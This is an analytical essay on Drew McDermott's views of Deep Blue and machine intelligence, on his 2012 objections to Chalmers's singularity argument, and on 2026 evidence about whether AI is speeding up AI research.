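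The philosopher Tim van Gelder defended Deep Blue differently. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), he denied that its search was blind. The number of possible sequences of moves grows too fast for any machine to examine them all, so Deep Blue needed rules of thumb about chess, which a team including a grandmaster had spent years refining. For van Gelder, a machine that uses such knowledge to choose its moves is thinking about them. Unlike McDermott's argument, this gives a positive reason to credit Deep Blue with thought. But it exaggerates how much chess knowledge the machine needed to narrow its search, because alpha-beta pruning discards vast numbers of sequences by logic alone.

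### Narrow, yet "a little bit" intelligent

McDermott's own reason for calling Deep Blue unintelligent was that it could do only one thing. It could win at chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or discuss the game it had just won. He thought the essence of intelligence was breadth, the ability to "react creatively to a wide variety of situations". Yet near the end of the article he called Deep Blue "a 'little bit' intelligent" because, in his view, it knew a tremendous amount about a very narrow area.

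Read literally, these verdicts contradict each other, but they are consistent if intelligence is a matter of degree, just as someone with ten dollars has some money but is not rich. McDermott never explained what determines the degree. If breadth is the essence of intelligence, a pocket calculator, which also excels in a tiny area, should be about as intelligent as Deep Blue. He evidently counted depth too, but he didn't say how much weight he gave it.

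Van Gelder avoided the problem by dividing intelligence into kinds. Deep Blue had "formal intelligence", the kind needed where the rules are exact and nothing outside the board matters, but no common sense. He therefore thought a machine could be genuinely intelligent without conversation or a wide range of skills. That describes Deep Blue better than "a little bit" does, but McDermott's standard is more useful for judging later machines because it specifies things they would have to do. Jaron Lanier would have rejected both. In *Why the Deep Blues?*, he argued that people who hear a computer called intelligent change their own behaviour to make it look good, when they should be demanding a more useful computer.

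### Breakthroughs, neural networks and machines that seem alive

McDermott wrote, without giving a date, that there were "no big breakthroughs on the horizon, no Grand Unified Theory of Thought". The first half of this prediction held for about fifteen years. Then in 2012 a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks went on to take over one field of AI after another. McDermott's defenders could say that this came from old ideas, faster chips and many small improvements, much as he described. But he expected "solid but unglamorous results" on separate problems, and a single network, such as a language model, now handles many of them. The second half has held up better, since nobody in 2026 has a unified theory of thought.

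McDermott knew about neural networks early. The ML Anthology's *McDermott, Drew V* lists a 1986 conference panel on them that he shared with Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the group behind the 2012 network. By 1997 McDermott was tired of the publicity about them. Time's cover story *Can Machines Think?* (1996), for instance, credited much recent progress on problems such as recognising faces to parallel computers that resembled the brain. McDermott thought researchers had just added neural networks to their toolkit, alongside Hidden Markov Models and game-tree search, as another technique that works some of the time. That was a fair description of the field in 1997 but a poor guide to its future, since speech recognition, his own example, later switched to neural networks.

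His toolkit picture has lasted best in chess. Stockfish, the strongest program, still uses alpha-beta search but now has a neural network to help score positions, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. In April 2026 its computer-chess rating was 3652, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily on a neural network but also searches, had 3444. With that gap, Stockfish should take roughly three-quarters of the points in games between them.

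A network can also play very well without searching during a game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes one that reached grandmaster level in fast online games by estimating the value of each legal move. The network is a little like McDermott's grandmaster, to whom the right move just occurs. But it learned from 15 billion move evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching, so its skill depends heavily on earlier search.

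Science Musings (March 1996) predicted that machines would "blow away Kasparov" once they learned chess by playing it, as people do. Kasparov lost the next year to a machine that programmers had tuned by hand, so the column was wrong about him. But it was a better guide to what came later than McDermott's article, because Leela and AlphaZero, the program it was modeled on, learned by playing against themselves.

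McDermott's last forecast was that computers might "come to seem alive before they come to seem intelligent". He expected the computing power behind Deep Blue to drive sensors, wheels and grippers as well, and people to regard the results as a weird kind of animal. He only called this possible, but the opposite happened. Language models impressed people with their intelligence while robots were still clumsy. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, two robots ran the 100 metres in less than Usain Bolt's record time, but Gil (2026) reports in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* that robots there had trouble picking up beans with tweezers and opening a jar. In the Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said one reason for the lag is that large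 AI models can already collect data, train and test themselves with little human help, while robotics has been slower to reach that point.

### Discussing the game, recognising a piece, picking it up

Deep Blue played superbly but could say nothing about its games. General language models can now discuss a game they have just played, though fluent commentary is easier to produce than sound commentary. Their play gives some idea of how well they follow a position. Of the models in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 played better than the average player on chess.com, whose rating is about 611, compared with Magnus Carlsen's 2839. *Game Arena* (2026) tested leading models from February 2026 and found that the weaker ones chose more and more illegal moves as games went on. A model that has lost track of the pieces will presumably explain the game badly too. Newer models have since replaced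 these, and an easy remedy is to have a chess program supply the analysis. *ChessQA* (2025) lists work on generating chess commentary, going back to 2018, that often does this.

Computers could recognise chess pieces before the general models arrived. *CVChess* (2025) describes a 2016 method that used no neural networks and identified 85% of pieces correctly once a person had marked the corners of the board. That is not accurate enough to record a game. If the errors were independent, the method would get all 32 pieces of a starting position right less than 1% of the time. The system in *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) doesn't need a person to mark the corners. One network finds and identifies the pieces in a photograph, another works out where the board is and which way it faces, and the program combines their results.

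Those systems are specialised, as Deep Blue was. General models can name pieces too, but *BYO-Eval* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 got worse at it as the camera moved away. Seeing the board is only part of the difficulty. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), two small open models chose worse moves than a program picking legal moves at random, even when given the position as text.

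Picking up the piece is still the hardest of the three. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) further trained a general robot-control model to move a king between two named squares with a cheap 3D-printed arm. The arm bends by up to 2 cm under load, and a grip a few millimetres off centre knocks the king over. After training on 128 human demonstrations, the model succeeded in 2 of 25 trials. When it was trained on 10,000 simulated demonstrations before the same 128, it succeeded in 18 of 25, the best result in the study. The king stood alone on the board, and the arm moved at a third of the speed of the human demonstrations. A better arm would presumably do better. Kripner and Straka also built a system that plays full games with all the pieces, but they did not measure how reliably it works.

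McDermott's standard of breadth requires one machine to do all of this. Engineers are now trying to meet it by using a general model to control a robot. *MotorMind* (2026) uses a vision-language model with no robot-specific training in several roles. In one, the model chooses the arm's next few actions; in another, it can only let a motion continue or stop it; and in a third, it watches the task as a whole. Wang went further in November 2026, announcing that Unitree's humanoids, running OpenAI's GPT-6, could paint and play chess without special training, as reported in *CEO Unitree tuyên bố robot hình người của hãng có thể thành* (Thiên Minh, 2026). A robot that does this reliably, and can talk about the game afterwards, would pass all three of McDermott's tests.

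## The 2012 reply to Chalmers on the singularity

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could build a still cleverer machine, which could do the same, and so on. People now call the result an intelligence explosion, or the singularity. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted to make the argument precise enough that sceptics would have to say which step they rejected.

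McDermott commented on the paper before publication and then wrote one of the 26 responses to it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal printed a faulty draft of his response after a miscommunication with the editors, so this section takes his objections from two accounts by people who disagreed with him. The first is Chalmers's reply to the commentators, also called *The Singularity*. The second is *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI.

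### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI by about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

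Each premise also carries the exception "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater. If a machine tried to design a better one and failed because the problem was too hard, that would show the argument is wrong, since such a failure is not a defeater.

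Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. McDermott thought people were machines, so he had little reason to disagree. His objections concern the other two premises.

### Ever-smaller gains

McDermott pointed out that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. If the first machine gains 1 unit of intelligence over its designer, the next gains ½ and the next ¼, the total gain never exceeds 2, however many generations follow. Chalmers had considered a similar case, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. Those machines would end up only about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

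Chalmers answered that his definitions excluded such a series. He had used δ (delta) for the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator, and had stipulated that every later machine exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ. Gains of ½ and ¼ fall short of the first gain of 1, so they don't qualify. If every generation gains at least 10%, the total passes a hundredfold, the figure Chalmers suggested for AI++, by the 49th generation.

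This answers the objection as McDermott put it, but a definition can't guarantee that the next machine will exist. Someone who expects the gains to shrink can accept the fixed δ and say that the series will stop after a machine or two. Chalmers agreed that a critic could question whether each machine would produce another. His reason for thinking that each one would was the proportionality thesis, which holds that if designers become more intelligent by some amount, the best systems they can design become more intelligent by the same amount.

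He gave a few arguments for it. A 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a further gain of more than 10%. He thought the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. He also argued that a designer who runs out of small improvements can sometimes see a very different design and switch to it.

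Chalmers didn't regard these arguments as conclusive. He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. McDermott attacked the weakest premise, but the premise's wording already ruled out his argument.

### Methods that can be extended

The second premise depends on building AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible because, as Chalmers observed, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. But if researchers get AI from machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm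 or train for longer.

McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument didn't need such a method, and he was plainly right about that. To get from AI to AI+, a method only has to extend slightly past the human level. The step from AI+ to AI++ doesn't depend on extendibility, because he expected more intelligent machines to keep finding new methods.

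McDermott also had a more modest version of his objection, which the reply to him doesn't discuss. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's survey of the responses, reports that McDermott doubted that direct programming or artificial evolution was extendible at all. He also doubted that anyone could count on better hardware, because breakthroughs in its design are discontinuous and unpredictable. If every route to AI stopped at the human level, the second premise would fail. Chalmers had already said that direct programming was unlikely to succeed. Developers took the machine learning route, which he had not ruled out, and have since extended it many times by training larger models on more data and improving the training.

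### P and NP

In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) made the much bolder claim that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast.

Suppose someone wants to know whether any selection from a list of very long numbers adds up to a given total. Checking one selection takes a few additions, but finding one that works by trying them all takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for n numbers, because each number can be in or out. At a billion attempts a second, a list of 20 numbers takes about a thousandth of a second, 40 numbers take 18 minutes, and 60 take more than 36 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more numbers in the same time. If the work grew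 as the cube of n instead, going from 20 numbers to 60 would multiply it by 27.

Some methods for this puzzle are better than trying every possibility. But the puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, no method can solve every case of the puzzle quickly.

As Muehlhauser and Salamon describe McDermott's formal definition, each step of an extendible method must yield a program that can solve, fast in the sense of P, every solvable problem of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size must grow with the number of steps. If the improvements themselves are quick to carry out, such a method would make P equal to NP. Roughly, one could solve a problem of any size in the class by running the improvements until they produced a program that could handle problems that big, and then running that program.

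Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require solving large NP-complete problems quickly. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who can't solve those problems quickly either. A program that always found a delivery route within 2% of the shortest would beat any human dispatcher, even if it never found the shortest. McDermott had seen the same thing in chess, where his own forecast failed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov without solving the game.

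They also granted that P probably differs from NP, so proving it would not establish McDermott's conclusion. Muehlhauser said in an online discussion that he had sent this answer to McDermott and that McDermott agreed with it. Muehlhauser did not think the answer dealt with everything else in McDermott's paper, but he considered Chalmers's reply adequate for those other points.

McDermott's own renaming test from 1976 would have exposed the mistake. If the formal property is called G0034, the theorem is that no method has G0034 unless P = NP, and a reader will immediately ask why an intelligence explosion should need G0034, a question that the word "extendible" made easy to miss.

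### Other dangers, and a large concession

McDermott also thought that spending much time on the singularity was a bad idea when environmental catastrophe, followed by nuclear war, was a more important subject. Chalmers replied that one topic can matter more than another without making the other unimportant. He thought that if there were even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions free to think about the environment.

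That is a good answer as long as so few people are involved. The number has since grown, and it is harder to divide money among causes than conversation among topics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) says that the idea helped move charitable giving from global health and development towards preventing catastrophes, including those that self-improving AI might cause. McDermott's complaint about priorities has more force against a large movement than it had against a few philosophers, though it has no bearing on whether a singularity will happen.

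Although Chalmers counted McDermott among the "wholehearted" sceptics, McDermott accepted that AI+ was possible. He said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thought the same reasoning made it surprising for evolution to have stopped even close to the maximum. But the claim that AI could be more intelligent than us is much weaker than the claim that it could be as far above us as we are above mice, and someone can consistently believe the first and doubt the second.

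Chalmers then argued that McDermott had conceded almost everything that mattered. He said that a being able to do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in about five years would be to us at least as we are to dogs, if not as we are to mice, and that hundreds of AI+ systems running very fast would be more impressive still. This falls short of AI++ by his own definitions, because in 2010 he had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence, but it would still matter enormously.

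A Google DeepMind report of 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, develops a similar idea. One of its leaders, Marcus Hutter, had contributed to the same symposium as McDermott. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article in Chinese, the report considers 1,000 human-level systems whose number grows tenfold each year, reaching 100 million after five years. It argues that so many systems, sharing what they know and thinking a hundred times faster than people, would amount to superintelligence. At that speed, a system would need about 18 days to do five years of human thinking, far longer than Chalmers's one second. Faster thinking also would not shorten an experiment that takes a month to run.

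### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Chalmers had wanted a detailed attack on the proportionality thesis in 2012, and David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later supplied one. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing fast through many rounds of self-improvement.

His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. After adjusting for inflation, $1 billion of research spending led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put much more money and many more people into semiconductor research as its productivity fell eighteenfold.

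A process can also be limited by its slowest part. If nine-tenths of the work in a program becomes instantaneous, the program runs only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. More computing power has also produced smaller gains than one might expect. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

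Thorstad is especially good on the Turing example. It is one case from the beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns will hold up through dozens of generations. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer.

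This leaves very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. But Chalmers allowed the explosion to take decades, and some of Thorstad's criticism is aimed at a faster one. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for what most believers have in mind.

Progress need not slow as ideas get harder if AI also does more of the research. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the research effort available, and the first improvement takes 12 months. If each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the next two might take 9 months and about 7. If each takes three times as much work, they would take 18 months and 27. The dispute is therefore about whether the difficulty of the problems grows faster than the effort AI can add.

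*New report*, which announced a long paper called *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, addresses the same question about returns, whether the process dies out or grows explosively. It suggests that the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence of increasing returns, since evolution kept favouring bigger brains. That evidence is indirect, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and designing better minds is a different skill.

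### AI research in the autumn of 2026

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so researchers can start to measure whether this speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of that research. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

A month later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help could be important without changing the overall pace, for instance if the remaining work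 was getting harder. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the October finding, which comes from a formal risk assessment.

The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating the company and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, which bears directly on McDermott's objection.

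These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

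METR's estimate nevertheless changed some forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Only three months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

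That "if" is the proportionality thesis applied to speed. METR's study supports the idea that better AI helps people make better AI, which is stronger evidence than Chalmers had in 2010. But like the Turing example, it covers the start of the process, and teams of people still design the systems, with help from AI. Google DeepMind's finding doesn't refute Chalmers either, because his last premise is about what happens once AI+ exists.

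Chalmers noted that his argument did not require a single quantity called intelligence. It could rest on programming ability, provided that better programmers can build still better ones. But he warned that an explosion in one ability might not improve others. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is better evidence about programming than about abilities such as scientific judgement.

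Progress could keep accelerating and still stay within McDermott's limit. Suppose successive gains are 1, ½ and ¼, as in his objection, but the first takes a year and each later one takes a third as long as the one before. Progress then speeds up from 1 unit a year to 1½ and then 2¼, and anyone measuring its pace would think an explosion was under way. After eighteen months progress would stop, with a total gain of 2. To tell this case from the one Chalmers describes, researchers would have to measure both the size of the gains and how quickly they arrive, across several generations of AI.
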